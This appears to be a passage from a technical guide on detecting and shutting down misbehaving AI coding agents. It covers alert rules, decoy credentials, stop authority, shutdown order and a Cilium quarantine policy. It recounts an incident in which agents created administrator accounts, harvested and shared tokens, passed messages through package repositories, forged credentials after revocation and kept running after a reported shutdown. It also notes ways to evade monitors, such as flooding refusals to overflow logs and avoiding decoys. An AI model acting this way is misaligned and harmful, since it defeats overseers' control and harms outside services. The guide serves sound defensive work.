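| Proxy requests | Proxy | Refusals, and uploads larger than the job explains |
| New accounts | Package service, Git server, cluster, cloud | Any account that no employee requested |
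| Privilege changes | The same services, and each host | Any change made with a workload's credential |

New accounts are rare enough for someone to check each one. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts in OpenAI's package service. An alert on those accounts could have exposed the intrusion nine days earlier.

Refused requests are more ambiguous. Podala Narasimha considers a spike in denied calls a strong sign of an attempted prompt injection, but a library update that contacts a new host would also cause one. The operator should record how many refusals a normal job produces and set the alert above that number. Hawk's proxy log can lose records, and it includes refused requests only up to a limit. An agent could reach that limit with trivial requests so that a more serious one goes unlogged, so a flood of refusals should itself raise an alert.

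A package service is easier to watch because its normal traffic is so monotonous. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes what to expect:

| Normal | Suspect |
|---|---|
| Short connections | A connection that stays open |
| Small downloads | Data moving outward in bulk |
| Requests that mostly succeed | A run of requests for packages that don't exist |
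| Clients that only fetch files | Any call to an administration function |

Two of these patterns can have innocent causes. Some machine-learning libraries are several gigabytes, so a long download isn't always suspicious. Language models also invent package names, and an agent that guesses a few times will produce a run of failed requests. Calls to an administration function and writes with a download-only credential have no such innocent explanation. An alert on writes would have exposed OpenAI's message boards.

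### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a key that looks real but grants no access. The operator puts it somewhere a legitimate job has no reason to read, such as a cloud credentials file in a folder the project doesn't use. The service that accepts real keys of that kind raises an alert when anyone tries to use the decoy. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate program uses it.

An agent in a sandbox without internet access may be unable to try the decoy key on an outside service, so the decoy has to look like a key for a service the agent can reach, such as the internal Git server. The proxy can also search the requests it decrypts for the key's text, which catches an agent that tries to send the key out unaltered.

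A decoy would probably have attracted OpenAI's agents, since one of them found 14 working tokens in a public dataset, checked what access they gave and posted them for the others. A more cautious agent might recognise a decoy or leave it alone, so an untouched decoy doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

Podala Narasimha proposes a related tripwire, a kernel rule that kills any process in the sandbox that opens the file where Kubernetes stores a cluster credential. This rule would probably never fire in the sandbox as published, because the file doesn't exist there and gVisor handles the request before it reaches the host's kernel. In an ordinary container, a decoy file at that path would make the rule work.

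### Who may stop a run, and how fast

Anyone on call should be able to stop a run without asking permission, but restarting it should require a second person. An unnecessary stop usually wastes a few hours of work, while OpenAI's decision in June to let a suspicious run continue led to far greater losses.

OpenAI's August 2026 plan sets two 30-minute targets. Software that reads the models' reasoning and actions should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they may end the run themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

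If an alert takes both periods in full, the agent has an hour. At 10 megabits a second, it could send out 4.5 gigabytes, more than enough for a project's source code but under half a percent of a terabyte of weights. Staff took hours to stop the run in the September DNS leak, which shows how hard the second target is to meet.

Several measures were still unfinished when OpenAI published the plan:

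- a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time
- a company-wide tool to halt all runs of a given workload, agent or test
- decoy-based tripwires and automated probes
- rules for which behaviour requires which response

The company-wide tool matters because staff have to find every copy of a model before they can stop it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

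A small organisation should build an automatic stop first, since it may have nobody awake at night. An alert starts a timer, and if nobody acknowledges the alert within perhaps ten minutes, the system cuts the job's network access. The system should also cut access if the monitoring stops reporting. A false alarm then only stalls the job until staff can reconnect it in the morning.

### The order of a shutdown

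1. Cut egress.
2. Revoke the credentials.
3. Pause the job and copy its memory, files and logs.
4. Delete the job and rebuild the machines it may have altered.

Podala Narasimha's emergency switch revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its pods and isolates its network. Podala Narasimha argues that revocation alone stops an agent that has no unsupervised route. OpenAI's incident is a good reason to cut egress first, because the agents could forge new administrator credentials after staff had revoked the old ones. A network block works even if nobody knows which credentials the agent holds. Shutting down the pods destroys evidence, so it should come last.

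Standard Kubernetes policies can only add permissions, so they can't cut off the coding agent. Cilium has deny rules that override permissions, and the operator can install one in advance:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumClusterwideNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: quarantine
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      quarantine: "true"
  ingressDeny:
  - fromEntities: ["all"]
  egressDeny:
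  - toEntities: ["all"]
```

The rule applies only to pods with the label `quarantine=true`. In an emergency, staff add the label to both the agent's pod and its proxy. If the agent may control the host, they block the machine at the outer firewall instead.

Next, they revoke the three credentials that the proxy holds for the task. If the agent became an administrator of any service, they also have to replace that service's signing keys and remove whatever the agent created. At OpenAI, staff removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods that agents had created, and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

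Evidence can disappear quickly because Kubernetes deletes the agent's workspace, a temporary volume, along with the pod. The pod's one-hour deadline may end the job before anyone has copied the files. With Firecracker, staff can pause the microVM and save its memory to disk, and Inspect has an option to keep a sandbox after a test. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face partly because staff had preserved files from an outside account the agents had used. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in.

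The operator should rehearse all four steps on a harmless job and time them. During the rehearsal, the operator has to check that the quarantine rule also drops existing connections, and that a request that worked a minute earlier now fails and appears in the log. After a real shutdown, the rebuilt environment has to pass the probe script again before any job restarts.
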